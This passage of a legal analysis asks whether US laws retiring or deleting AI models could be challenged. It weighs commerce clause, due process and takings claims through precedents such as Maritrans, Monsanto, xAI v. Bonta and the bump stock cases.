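Providers would also argue that a state retirement schedule burdens interstate commerce, even if Congress had passed no law on the subject. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes that argument hard to win. California had banned the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, and nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. The Supreme Court rejected the producers' challenge and declined to adopt a general rule against state laws that change how companies behave elsewhere. A retirement law that treated local and out-of-state providers alike would therefore have a strong defence. But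 five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce. One of them, Justice Barrett, still voted against the producers because she thought a court could not weigh their costs against the law's moral benefits. A provider with good evidence that one state's rule would force it to withdraw a model nationwide might therefore have some chance of winning. A state law that tried to regulate sales between companies and customers in other states would be much harder to defend.

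Due process would affect the procedure more than the outcome. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that let inspectors halt dangerous mining at once, because the operator could get a prompt hearing afterwards. The emergency orders in both July bills follow the same pattern. A statute that retires every model above a certain age does not normally require a hearing for each provider, but an agency that picks out a particular model should expect to give one. If a provider challenged the whole law as unreasonable, a court would usually ask only whether the legislature had a rational basis for it, which is an easy test for a safety law to pass.

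A company named in a law could claim that the law was a "bill of attainder", a legislative punishment without trial, which the Constitution forbids. In *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018), a federal appeals court rejected that claim from a Russian security company whose software Congress had banned from government computers, because it saw the ban as a precaution and not a punishment. Kaspersky kept its private customers, though, and a provider whose model Congress banned outright would lose more. Drafters can mostly avoid the issue by writing general criteria, even if only a few companies currently meet them.

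State "right to compute" laws are the weakest obstacle. Montana passed the first in 2025. It requires that government restrictions on private use of computing resources for lawful purposes be "demonstrably necessary" and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A Montana agency or city that tried to retire models on its own authority could have trouble meeting that standard, particularly if it targeted people running open-weight models on their own machines. But a state legislature can generally pass a later statute that makes an exception, and no state law can bind Congress. The state could also argue that running a retired model is no longer a lawful purpose, though a court might well reject that argument as circular, because accepting it would leave the Montana law with almost no effect.

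## Identifying the property a retirement order would affect

If a retirement law survived those other challenges, the provider could still bring a takings claim, but it would first have to show that the order affected something it owned. Judge Schall (2003) explained in *Maritrans Inc. v. United States* that the Federal Circuit asks whether the claimant has a property interest and, only if so, whether the government took it. The Constitution does not define property, so courts look to other law, usually state law.

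*Maritrans* is especially useful here because the statute at issue set a retirement schedule. In 1990, after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, Congress required new oil tankers and barges to have double hulls. It also set dates, based on size and age, after which existing single-hull vessels had to leave service in US waters unless their owners added a second hull. Maritrans, which ran a fleet of oil barges, sued for compensation. Adding a second hull had cost it about $14 million a barge.

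The Federal Circuit held that Maritrans's barges were property because the company owned them and could sell, move or alter them, even though the law restricted their main use. The court rejected the government's argument that Maritrans was really claiming a right to use public waterways, which no company owns. Maritrans still lost its claim for the eight barges that the court considered in full, because the court found no taking.

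An AI provider would say that its property is the model, while the government would say that the provider is claiming permission to sell a service. *Maritrans* favours the provider, although that case concerned barges, which are physical objects, whereas a model's weights are information.

### Weights, machines, patents and copyright

Trade secret law probably gives the weights of a hosted model their best legal protection. A trade secret is information that gives a company an advantage because the company keeps it from competitors. Weights fit that description well, since a rival who obtained them could offer the same service without paying for the training. Musser (2026) writes in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that trade secrecy is often the only protection available to AI companies. Copyright requires a human author, but weights come from a mathematical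 training process. A patent can cover a specific invention but not an abstract idea, such as the description of a new model architecture.

Retirement would leave in place any patents a provider holds on parts of its model. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, but it does not guarantee a right to sell the product, as Patterson found when Kentucky banned his patented oil. It is also unsettled whether the Takings Clause covers patents. Musser mentions *Oil States v. Greene's Energy*, a 2018 decision in which the Supreme Court called patents "public franchises", but the Court also warned there against concluding that patents are not property under the clause.

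Copyright does cover the software that people write to run a model. The provider could normally use that software again with the next model.

Servers and chips are plainly property, whether the provider or a cloud company owns them. But an order retiring one model would not stop anyone from running another on the same machines, so the hardware is more like the open lot in Gage than the specialised planing mill in La Mesa.

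No court appears to have decided whether model weights are property under the Takings Clause. A provider that had kept its weights secret would rely on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), which held that the Clause protected trade secrets in pesticide data to the extent that state law recognised them as property.

### What Monsanto owned and what the government had promised

Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental data before it could sell a pesticide. The data had cost Monsanto more than $23.6 million to produce. Federal law let the agency use the data to assess competitors' applications and make much of it public.

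In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause protected data Monsanto had submitted to the EPA, to the extent that they were trade secrets under Missouri law. The Court noted that a trade secret, like ordinary property, can be transferred or put in a trust, and passes to the trustee if its owner goes bankrupt. It rejected the EPA's argument that the federal statute overrode state property law, because that would leave the clause with no force. A retirement statute therefore could not defeat a takings claim just by declaring that the weights of old models are no longer property.

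Whether the government had taken the secrets depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted them. From October 1972 to September 1978, the statute guaranteed that trade secrets would be kept confidential. Publishing data submitted in that period could be a taking, unless the statute's arbitration procedure compensated the company. From October 1978, the statute allowed the agency to publish much of the data and protected new data from use in competitors' applications for only ten years. Monsanto had accepted those terms in return for permission to sell, so it could not reasonably expect more protection than they gave.

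Before October 1972 the statute had neither promised secrecy nor authorised disclosure. The majority held that Monsanto should have realised the government might want to publish its data, because pesticides had long been a matter of public concern. Justice O'Connor disagreed and thought that publishing the older data would also be a taking.

Government licences for AI models could shape expectations in the same way. If a licence required a model to leave service four years after release, a provider that accepted it could hardly count on a fifth year. If the licence guaranteed five years and the government ended service after three, the provider would have a much better claim. Most models now in service were released when no federal law addressed how long they could stay, so they are most like Monsanto's oldest data. But pesticides, unlike AI models, had been regulated for decades, so a court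 might be less willing to find that AI providers should have expected retirement.

Monsanto did not dispute the government's power to restrict the sale and use of pesticides. The Court said a challenge to that power would have failed, because such restrictions are "the burdens we all must bear" for living and doing business in a civilised community. The Court did not have to decide the point, but a government defending a retirement schedule would quote this passage.

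### Three judges and a list of tobacco additives

A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to list the additives in each brand in descending order of quantity. The state could publish a list if doing so "could reduce risks to public health". The companies had spent millions of dollars on their formulas and had tried and failed to copy each other's. A published list would have made copying much easier.

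The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, blocked the law in 2002, but its three judges took three different positions. Judge Torruella (2002), in *Philip Morris Incorporated v. F Reilly*, applied the three-factor *Penn Central* test and found a taking. He did not want to extend the total-loss rule from land to trade secrets. Judge Selya agreed with the result but, on Musser's reading, thought publication was a taking because it completely destroyed the property right. Judge Lipez dissented, but he and Torruella agreed on a three-part test, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2004) pointed out. Different majorities supported the test and the result, so the case gives later courts little guidance on method.

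Torruella also reasoned that the tobacco companies had a stronger claim than Monsanto had after 1978, because Monsanto had already handed over its data knowing the terms, while the tobacco companies were resisting a demand for theirs. The distinction is weak, since a pesticide maker that withheld its data could not have registered its product. But if courts accept it, Congress could not eliminate an AI provider's existing expectations just by passing a licensing law with harsher terms.

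The Massachusetts regulations let a tobacco company prevent publication of a brand's formula by withdrawing the brand from the state's market. A retirement order would require a provider to withdraw its model, the same step the tobacco companies could have taken to protect their secrets.

### xAI's claim against California

*xAI v. Bonta* is the first important test of how these precedents apply to AI. The case concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models released since the start of 2022. Elon Musk's company xAI sued three days before the law took effect, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets without compensation. xAI also brought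 free speech and vagueness claims.

Hattingh (2026) explained in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that xAI made two takings arguments. It argued that the state was appropriating its secrets outright and, as a fallback, that the law was a regulatory taking. Hattingh thought the first argument was unlikely to succeed, partly because a high-level summary need not reveal any particular secret. For example, a developer could say that it filters its data without explaining how.

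On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law for the company during the lawsuit. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) reports that he accepted that details about datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, but found xAI's description of its own secrets too general. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes from his order, in which he criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

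xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The case in the lower court is on hold and developers still have to publish their summaries. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so even a win for xAI would not finally settle the takings claim.

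A provider fighting a retirement order would find it easier to identify its property than to show that the order harmed its trade secret. The order would name or describe the model, and the weights are a particular set of files. But a retirement order need not disclose those weights. Even AB 2013 does not require a company to publish weights, as CAIDP noted in support of the law in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026).

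California can argue that a company accepts disclosure as a condition of doing business there, but Hattingh found this less convincing for models already released, since their developers can no longer choose to stay out of the market. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, likewise thought that the law's retroactivity could strengthen xAI's claim. A retirement schedule for models already in service would have the same problem.

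### Why withdrawal is different from disclosure

If a government published a model's weights, the trade secret would end immediately and permanently. Retirement leaves the weights secret, so the provider can still keep competitors from using them, but it can no longer earn money by serving the model to customers where the order applies.

How much else the provider loses depends on the order's wording. The table starts from a federal order that only ends access for customers in the United States.

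| Use of the weights | Still possible under that order? | Could a broader order forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping them from competitors | Yes | Yes, by requiring publication, though retirement gives no reason to |
| Storing them | Yes | Yes, by requiring deletion |
| Studying the model or running it in-house | Yes | Yes, by banning all operation |
| Training successors with its help | Yes | Yes, by covering models trained on its outputs |
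| Selling access abroad | Yes, if other countries allow it | Congress could forbid it; a state would have great difficulty |
| Selling the weights to another company | Yes, though a buyer could not serve US customers either | Yes, by banning transfers |

These remaining uses support the government's position, but a provider has a reasonable answer. In *Monsanto*, the Court considered it irrelevant that the company could still use its data after publication, because a trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives over competitors. A provider could argue that the same reasoning applies here, since sole possession of the weights gives no advantage in a market where the model is banned.

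The argument is good evidence of economic loss, but it does not show that the government has taken the secret. Competitors still cannot use the weights, and the provider may still benefit from them. For example, it could use the old model to produce training data for a new one, or as a baseline in tests. Those uses might be worth more than the remaining sales to a large company with several newer models, but very little to a small company with only one model.

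An order to delete the weights would be much closer to destroying property. The provider would lose every use in the table and could not get them back if the regulator turned out to be wrong. To justify this without compensation, a regulator would probably need evidence as strong as Virginia had when it ordered cedars cut down. The evidence would have to show that the stored weights were dangerous in themselves, for example because the provider could not protect them from theft.

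### How a licence would change the claim

Paul Conti caught swordfish in the Atlantic with drift gillnets, which the federal government later banned in that fishery. In *Conti v. United States* (2002), the Federal Circuit held that his permit was not property because he could not sell it, it gave him no exclusive right to the fish, and the government could revoke it. His boat, nets and gear were property, as Judge Schall recalled in *Maritrans*, but the claim over them also failed because Conti could still put them to other uses.

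AI providers do not currently need a federal licence to offer a model. If Congress required one that providers could not transfer and officials could revoke, the licence would probably not be property. The provider would still own the weights, however, and could still bring a takings claim over them if officials refused to renew the licence. A licence that the provider could sell, or that guaranteed a fixed term, would be more likely to count as property.

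Another fishing case, *American Pelagic Fishing v. United States* (2004), might help the government further. The Federal Circuit held that owning a large fishing ship did not include a right to catch mackerel and herring with it in federal waters, because Congress had taken control of fishing there years before the owner acquired the ship. By analogy, the owner of a model trained after a licensing law passed might never have had a right to offer it without a licence.

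The analogy is much weaker for models already in service. The government manages the fish as a public resource but has never had comparable control over the market for AI services. A provider could also point out that Maritrans had a property interest in its barges even though they used public waters.

### Lost contracts, goodwill and expected revenue

Retirement would also end sales that a provider expected to make, some of them under signed contracts. Courts treat contracts as property, as the Supreme Court noted in *Monsanto*, but a government can make a contract worthless without taking it.

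The leading authority is *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923). Omnia had a contract to buy a large quantity of steel plate from a steel company below the market price. During the First World War, the government requisitioned the company's entire output for 1918 and told it not to deliver to Omnia. Omnia sued for compensation. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the government had taken the steel, not the contract. The requisition had frustrated the contract by making performance impossible, and the Court did not treat that as a taking.

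A retirement order would have much the same effect on a provider's contracts. The government would not be collecting the customers' payments or demanding the service for itself. The result might be different if it ordered the provider to transfer its customers to a government-run service. If a federal agency had itself promised to buy access to the model, the provider would normally sue it for breach of contract rather than for a taking.

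The profit a provider hoped to make is even harder to claim as separate property. In *College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid* (1999), a bank accused a Florida state agency of falsely advertising a competing savings product. The Supreme Court held that a company's assets, including its goodwill, are property, but that the activity of doing business and making a profit is not. The case concerned due process and whether the bank could sue a state, so it does not directly settle a takings claim, but its definition of property would still help a government defend a retirement order.

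If the weights are property, the revenue they were expected to earn could also help to show how much value the order removed. *Maritrans* is a partial example. The company complained about lost years of income, but the court identified the barges as the property.

Goodwill, the value of a company's reputation and customer relationships, is an asset under *College Savings Bank*. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the government had to pay for something similar. The army had run a laundry for several years during and after the Second World War, and the Supreme Court held that the owner could claim for the temporary loss of its customer routes. A retirement order would not transfer a provider's customers to the government, and many of them might move to the provider's newer model. If they left for a competitor, the loss would look more like the one in *Omnia* than the one in *Kimball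 Laundry*.

### What deployers, holders of copies and users own

A deployer would keep the software it has built around a model, the instructions it has written and its test records, which it generally owns, although retirement may make some of them much less useful. It would lose access to a model that belongs to another company, under a contract that may already let the provider end the service at short notice. Omnia was in much the same position, as a buyer whose supplier had to stop delivering. A deployer's constitutional claim is therefore probably weaker than the provider's, even if its costs are high and fairness favours helping it.

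Some deployers pay to have a hosted model trained further on their own data. Ownership of the resulting weights depends on the contract, and the deployer may have no right to a copy. The deployer can usually keep the training data, which might help it customise a replacement.

Downloaded open-weight models are different because the developer has published the weights, so under *Monsanto* it no longer has a trade secret in them. It may still own a brand and a hosting business. A person who downloads the weights owns their computer and has a copy of the files, usually under a licence that sets out how they may use them. The licence is the developer's permission, so it cannot stop a legislature from banning that use. If a law banned running the model, the person could still use the computer for almost anything else.

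A company that has customised an open-weight model may have a better claim. If it kept the modified weights private, they could be a trade secret, even though anyone can download the original. An order covering modified copies would then affect the company's own property, and a deletion order could destroy it.

Buyers of products with an embedded model own a physical object. If a retirement order disabled a model that a hospital's scanner could not work without, the hospital could identify the scanner itself as the affected property, as Maritrans did with its barges. Its claim would be much weaker if the manufacturer could replace the model with an update.

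Ordinary users of a hosted model own the least. They may have rights in what they wrote and in the answers they saved, and subscribers may be owed a refund for unused time they have paid for. A user's attachment to a model, even after two years of daily use, does not give them a property right in keeping it available.

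## Testing a retirement order under the Takings Clause

A provider that owns its weights still has to show that a retirement order took them. Courts look first for a physical appropriation, which almost always requires compensation. If they find none, they ask whether the regulation left the property with no economic use. Most claims fail both tests, and courts then weigh the circumstances under *Penn Central*, where the government usually wins. Courts would probably also apply *Penn Central* to an order that let the provider keep its weights, but it is less clear which test they would apply to an order to delete them.

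### Physical appropriation

New York once required landlords to let cable television companies attach wires and small boxes to their buildings. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a permanent physical occupation is a taking, however little space it uses.

The Court applied the same approach to goods in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A programme to stabilise raisin prices required growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47 per cent in one season. The Court held that the government must pay when it takes a car or a crop, just as when it takes a house. It acknowledged that a limit on production might have cost the growers as much without being a physical taking, so the form of a law can matter more than its cost.

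*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) extended the rule to temporary access. California had let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *U.S. Supreme Court Embraces Property Owner's Right to Exclude* (2021). Six justices held that this was a taking. They made an exception for safety inspections that a government requires in return for a permit. That exception would probably cover a licensing rule that let officials test a model on the provider's servers.

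A retirement order that closed a hosted model to customers would be closer to the production limit discussed in *Horne* than to the raisin reserve, because it would not occupy the servers or transfer the weights to anyone. The provider would have a much better claim if the government demanded a copy of the weights for its own use, or made the provider run the model for an agency without payment.

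### Orders to destroy property or give it up

A deletion order would destroy the provider's property without the government gaining anything. The closest comparison is the litigation over bump stocks, devices that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost like a machine gun. After a gunman used them in the 2017 Las Vegas mass shooting, a federal agency classified them as machine guns. Owners had until 26 March 2019 to destroy them or hand them over, and several sued for compensation.

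The Federal Circuit rejected two of these claims on the same day, in *McCutchen v. United States* and *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (2021). The federal ban on machine guns was older than bump stocks, so the majority reasoned that it had limited the owners' title from the start. The owners therefore had no established right to keep or transfer the devices, according to extracts published by Fed Circuit Blog (2021). Judge Wallach agreed with the result but would have relied on the police power, as the trial court had. The Federalist Society criticised that defence because every Supreme Court decision the agency had cited concerned a state law. The criticism has some force, since Congress has no general police power.

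In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a bump stock is not a machine gun under the statute, which removed most of the support for the Federal Circuit's reasoning. The Court of Federal Claims, which tries most compensation claims against the national government, then let owners argue that the destruction order was a physical taking, according to the property law blog Inverse Condemnation (2025). On 5 June 2026, the same court ruled in the *Modern Sportsman* litigation that such an order could be a physical taking (Inverse Condemnation, 2026). This ruling would help a provider resist a deletion order, although the court has not yet found that the government owes anything. The government could no longer rely on *McCutchen* unless a valid law had already limited the provider's right to keep the weights.

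Other courts have been less sympathetic to owners when the government does not acquire the banned property. Maryland banned bump stocks and similar devices in 2018. In *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020), the Fourth Circuit held 2–1 that the ban was not a taking, because the state did not take the devices for itself or for anyone else.

From July 2017, California's ban on magazines that hold more than ten rounds covered magazines that people already owned. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit similarly rejected a takings claim against the ban because the government acquired nothing and owners could modify or sell their magazines, according to Justia's *Duncan v. Bonta*. The court reaffirmed that part of the decision in *Duncan v. Bonta* (2025).

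The second of two questions the owners have put to the Supreme Court is whether a state may make people give up lawfully acquired property without compensation (SCOTUSblog's *Duncan v. Bonta*). In August 2026 the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm reported that the justices had relisted the petition more than 20 times and then held it over the summer (NRA-ILA's *Supplemental Brief Filed in NRA-Supported Duncan v. Bonta Highlights Circuit Split*). The Court has also taken up bans on certain rifles, with arguments scheduled for 2 December, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 11/30/2026* (2026). The Third Circuit struck down New Jersey's magazine ban in July, but on Second Amendment grounds. If the Supreme Court does the same, its ruling will be of little use to AI providers, whereas a ruling on the takings question could be very useful to them.

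### Goods that can no longer earn money

A provider could also invoke the total-loss rule from *Lucas*, but that case was about land. The majority wrote that the owner of personal property "ought to be aware" that a new regulation might make it worthless, at least if its only productive use is sale or manufacture for sale. The Court did not need that statement to decide the case, but it repeated the point in *Horne*.

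Lower courts have left some room for argument. Judge Torruella declined to extend the rule to trade secrets in the tobacco case. The Federal Circuit applied the rule to barges in *Maritrans* but found that they still had some use, so it never had to award compensation for goods on this ground. An AI provider could argue that weights resemble a barge more than a crop, because the provider uses them to supply a service and does not sell them. The distinction is reasonable, but no court appears to have adopted it for a model.

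The government's best authority on goods is *Andrus v. Allard* (1979). The government had banned traders from selling Native American artefacts decorated with the feathers of eagles and other protected birds, even if the birds had died before federal law protected them. The Supreme Court found no taking. The traders could still keep the artefacts, move them, give them away, leave them in a will and perhaps charge people to see them. The Court thought lost future profit was weak support for a takings claim when the owner kept the property.

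A retirement order would likewise end a commercial use while leaving the provider in possession of the model. The provider could answer that the traders in *Andrus* could still earn money in at least one way. Three justices in *Hodel v. Irving* (1987) also wrote that the Court had effectively limited *Andrus* to its facts. The *Horne* majority still treated *Andrus* as good law, but distinguished it because the raisin growers had lost possession as well as the right to sell.

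Florida's ban on greyhound racing is a more recent example of a business losing its market while keeping its property. In November 2018, voters chose to end commercial dog racing and betting on it after 31 December 2020. Owners kept their dogs, and the tracks could continue other forms of gambling. A federal appeals court resolved one challenge, *Support Working Animals v. DeSantis* (2021), without ruling on the merits, because the owners had sued an official who did not enforce the ban. The ban shows that a two-year phase-out of an industry is politically possible, but the decision is a weak precedent on compensation.

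### The *Penn Central* test and recent decisions

The *Penn Central* test comes from a dispute over Grand Central Terminal in New York. Its owner wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 storeys above the station, but the city had made the station a protected landmark and refused permission. In 1978 the Supreme Court found no taking, partly because the owner could keep running the station profitably and transfer some of its unused building rights to nearby sites.

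The Court weighed the economic impact, the interference with investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action, but gave no formula for combining them. A strong showing on one factor may not be enough to establish a taking, and it was not enough for Maritrans.

The Supreme Court does not appear to have changed the test in 2025 or 2026. Its main takings decision of that period, *Pung v. Isabella County*, concerned what an owner receives after a county sells property for unpaid tax. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Taxpayers Are Not Entitled To Receive* (2026), the justices unanimously used the price at a fair auction as the baseline, not a higher estimate of market value. The ruling affects how much a government owes after a taking, and its reasoning depends heavily on the history of tax sales.

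The Court also turned down chances to revisit the subject. In March 2026 it refused to hear a California water dispute in which the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), a business-friendly legal group, had urged it to overhaul regulatory takings law (WLF, *United Water Conservation District v. United States*, 2026). In June it declined a case about stricter zoning in the Florida Keys (Bolado, *High Court Won't Hear Florida Takings Case*, 2026).

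*Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024) could matter if Congress licensed AI models. The Supreme Court held that a condition on a building permit does not escape takings review just because a legislature imposed it (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Supreme Court Rules There Is No "Legislative Exception" to the Takings Clause*). A provider might use the case against a licence that required it to surrender a copy of its weights, but the case would help less against a law that only set a date for retiring the model.

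Governments should still be careful about relying on old statements in their favour. Wolf (2026), in *Cornerstones and Keystones*, argues that the Roberts Court has quietly overruled several takings precedents by ignoring or neutralising essential language in them. The Court could treat *Andrus* similarly.

### The single-hull barges

*Maritrans* is the closest precedent for a retirement schedule. The company bought its fleet in 1987 for about $240 million, and Congress passed the double-hull law three years later. About 90 per cent of its tank vessels did not comply. The law cut the useful lives of the company's single-hull barges from sixty years to between five and twenty-five.

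Maritrans sued in 1996. By the 2001 trial ruling, the case had narrowed to eight barges. The company had sold five of them for between $2.2 million and $3.4 million each and had collected $7.8 million in insurance for one damaged in a collision. It had refitted one and was refitting another, at about $14 million each, although it had valued those two barges at $8 million each when it bought the fleet.

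Maritrans won several of the preliminary arguments. The government invoked the nuisance exception, but the courts decided that carrying oil in a single-hull barge is not a nuisance by itself. The government also argued that a shipping company should have expected tougher rules. The Coast Guard had proposed double hulls in 1980 but withdrew the proposal in 1982 after a National Academy of Sciences study. The trial judge accepted that in 1987 Maritrans could reasonably expect to use the barges for their full working lives.

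Maritrans then argued that its loss was total, because a single-hull barge would be worthless after its retirement date. The Federal Circuit refused to consider those later years separately from the years in which the barges had earned money. It relied on *Rith Energy v. United States*, in which a coal company lost its mining permit after extracting some of its coal. The company had asked the judges to consider only the coal left in the ground, and they had found that artificial.

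Judge Hodges (2001), who decided the case at trial, compared the schedule to a permit to carry oil for 15 to 18 years. He noted that a 91 per cent fall in value had not counted as a total loss in *Rith*. Under this reasoning, the revenue an AI provider earned before a retirement date would weaken its takings claim, even if the model could earn nothing afterwards.

The company also lost on the other two *Penn Central* factors. The appeal judges would not reweigh the evidence that had convinced Congress double hulls would reduce spills. The requirement covered every company carrying oil in the same trade, and those companies profited from an activity that created the risk. Maritrans cited *Yancey*, the case of the healthy turkeys, but Schall answered that even a carefully run single-hull barge could be punctured in a collision. The court also accepted the trial judge's finding that the law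 had reduced the value of the eight barges by only 13.1 per cent.

Proving that it had reasonable expectations therefore did not change the result for Maritrans. According to MarineLink, the company's chairman, Stephen VanDyck, said it had felt obliged to its shareholders to try to recover the cost and would not appeal.

The Federal Circuit sent claims for seven more barges back to the trial court, which had considered them premature, and the claims seem to have gone no further. Maritrans said in its annual report for 2003 that it intended to refit all its single-hull barges at a total cost of more than $200 million. By then it had finished refitting two of the seven, had a third in the shipyard and had signed a contract for a fourth.

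### A closer look at the 13.1 per cent

Using the company's own figures, Hodges added up what Maritrans had received from sales, insurance and profits during the phase-out. The total, $81.5 million, was 86.9 per cent of $93.8 million, so he put the loss at 13.1 per cent.

He described the $93.8 million as the value of the barges before the taking, but his table labels the same figure "Profits beyond 2005". If the label is right, he counted the profits Maritrans made during the phase-out, about $60 million, in what it kept, but should also have counted them in what it would have had without the law. Including them in both gives a fall from about $153.8 million to $81.5 million, or 47 per cent. That rough figure leaves out discounting and any later income from the two refitted barges.

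The Federal Circuit did not examine this because Maritrans offered no alternative analysis of the figures on appeal. A 47 per cent loss might not have changed the result, since courts have upheld laws that cut property values by 75 per cent or more. But *Maritrans* is poor evidence that a retirement schedule with a long grace period reduces the property's value by only about an eighth. An AI provider in the same position should present its own calculation at trial.

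Treating the barges as a group also hid large differences between them. By Hodges's method, Maritrans gained 22 per cent on the Ocean 90 but lost 50 per cent on the Maritrans 192.

### One model, a model family or the whole business

The same problem would arise for AI, where a loss can look total or trivial depending on what the court compares it with. Suppose a provider expects a model to earn $600 million in profit over its commercial life, and the law ends the model's service after it has earned $450 million. The provider expects $3 billion in profit from the family the model belongs to, and $10 billion from its whole business.

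| What the court looks at | Expected profit without the law | Profit lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the time after the deadline | $150 million | $150 million | 100% |
| The model over its whole life | $600 million | $150 million | 25% |
| The model family | $3 billion | $150 million | 5% |
| The whole business | $10 billion | $150 million | 1.5% |

A court would almost certainly not consider the time after the deadline in isolation. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), where a planning agency had stopped all building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months. The landowners said they had lost all use of their land for that time. The Court held that it could not treat those 32 months as property separate from the owners' much longer interest in the land.

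*Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017) is the leading case on how to draw a property's spatial boundaries. A family owned two adjoining riverside lots, and local rules stopped them from selling or building on one separately. That lot had lost roughly nine-tenths of its value on its own, but the two lots together had lost less than a tenth. The majority counted the lots as one property after considering how state and local law treated the land, its physical characteristics, and whether the restricted lot added value to the other.

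Those criteria concern land and do not fit software exactly. A provider could argue by analogy that each model is a separate set of files with its own name, price and retirement date. A law that listed models individually would support that view. The government would point out that models in a family share code and training data, and that a provider may use one to help train the next. If customers of the retired model moved to a newer one from the same company, the government would also want to count the revenue from those customers.

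The billboard cases offer some support for a broader unit. In *Naegele Outdoor Advertising v. City of Durham* (1988), the Fourth Circuit sent a challenge to a sign ban back to the trial court, partly because the judge had to decide which signs to count together. The judge then treated the company's signs across the Durham area as one unit and found no taking.

The single model still seems the most natural choice. In *Maritrans*, the courts counted only the barges the company claimed it had lost, not its whole fleet. Using the whole business would be hardest to justify, because a large company would almost never have a claim, while a small one could recover for an identical loss. In a footnote in *Lucas*, the Supreme Court called a New York court's decision to count a claimant's other nearby property "unsupportable".

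Whether a court measured the loss against the model or the whole business would matter least for a young company with only one model. If the law took effect when that model had earned $60 million of the expected $600 million, the company would lose 90 per cent by either measure. It would still have to overcome the other factors, but its claim would be much stronger than Maritrans's.

### Expectations and the character of the order

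Providers that released models before any retirement law existed could argue, as Maritrans did, that they had no reason to expect one. Courts would probably accept that for most models now in service. But a provider would also have to show how long it expected to use the model, and one that normally withdraws models after two years would struggle to show that it relied on having ten years of use.

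A provider's position would weaken if AI became a heavily regulated industry. In April 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court held that the operator of waste-fluid disposal wells, which the state had temporarily closed after earthquakes, had no reasonable investment-backed expectation of operating them, according to Inverse Condemnation's *Penn Central*. The company had known when it bought the property that the state might tighten the rules. The decision is in tension with *Maritrans*, where working in a highly regulated industry did not defeat the owner's expectations. A court might reconcile the two by asking how specific the warning had been. The emergency shutdown bills that Congress considered in 2026 gave providers notice of possible shutdowns in an emergency, but not of mandatory retirement on a fixed date for a well-behaved model.

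The character of the order would depend mainly on evidence of danger and on who had to comply. A schedule would be easiest to defend if it applied to every provider and addressed a risk that all the covered models shared. If the legislature could show that older models were easier for attackers to misuse, it could compare them to hulls that were easier to puncture. A provider whose model had passed a demanding test could still rely on *Yancey*.

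The government could struggle to show that the law applied uniformly if only three or four companies sold models old enough to be covered. The law could still be fair, because a rule can apply only to the companies that create a particular risk. But a judge would be more suspicious if the cut-off protected a favoured company's models and not its main rival's, or if the law exempted government contractors using the same model.

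A uniform retirement schedule would probably survive *Penn Central* if it had a serious safety reason and gave each model enough time to earn most of its expected profit. The government would have a clearly weaker case for an age limit that rested on little evidence and ended a new model's service after a few months.

### Where the comparison with barges breaks down

The double-hull law regulated a feature of the vessel that the owner could change. Maritrans could keep using its barges by adding a second hull, which cost at most about half as much as a new barge, according to its 2003 annual report. Maritrans reused at least 80 per cent of the original steel in the refitted barges.

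A safety standard for AI could likewise let a provider comply by upgrading an old model. Under a schedule based only on age, the provider could comply only by withdrawing the model, because it can't change the release date. The provider might be able to carry some of the old model's value into a new one through training data, but a court might consider that a replacement rather than a refit.

A retired model would also be harder to resell than a barge. Maritrans sold five barges for an average of 92 per cent of what it had paid for them, partly because the buyers could refit them or use them until their retirement dates. The Federal Circuit relied on these sales when it found that Maritrans still had valuable property. Few companies would pay much for a model that nobody could offer in the United States, and a provider might refuse to sell its weights to anyone who could use them abroad.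 The government would therefore need other evidence that a retired model had some value.

Maritrans also had 12 to 15 years after the law passed before it had to retire its eight barges, whereas a schedule for AI models might allow two or three. But the company lost decades of expected use, while a model may have few profitable years ahead of it. A two-year grace period could therefore be a larger share of a model's commercial life than 15 years was of a barge's.

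The comparison with Maritrans and the feather traders fails if the order leaves the model with no permitted use. A provider that had to delete its weights, or could not run them even for research, would be worse off than they were. The government could still cite the revenue earned before the deadline, as it did with the barges. But a provider that received the order soon after release would have a serious claim for compensation, and it might not need to win under *Penn Central* if the court treated forced destruction as a physical taking.

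### When a provider would have to sue

A provider that waits to sue until its model goes offline may miss the deadline. In *National Advertising Co. v. City of Raleigh* (1991), a 1983 city ordinance let oversized billboards stay up for another five and a half years. The company sued about a month after that period ended. The Fourth Circuit held that the company had sued too late, because its claim arose when the ordinance took effect and cut the signs' expected lives from 30 years to five and a half. North Carolina's three-year time limit had expired while the signs were still up.

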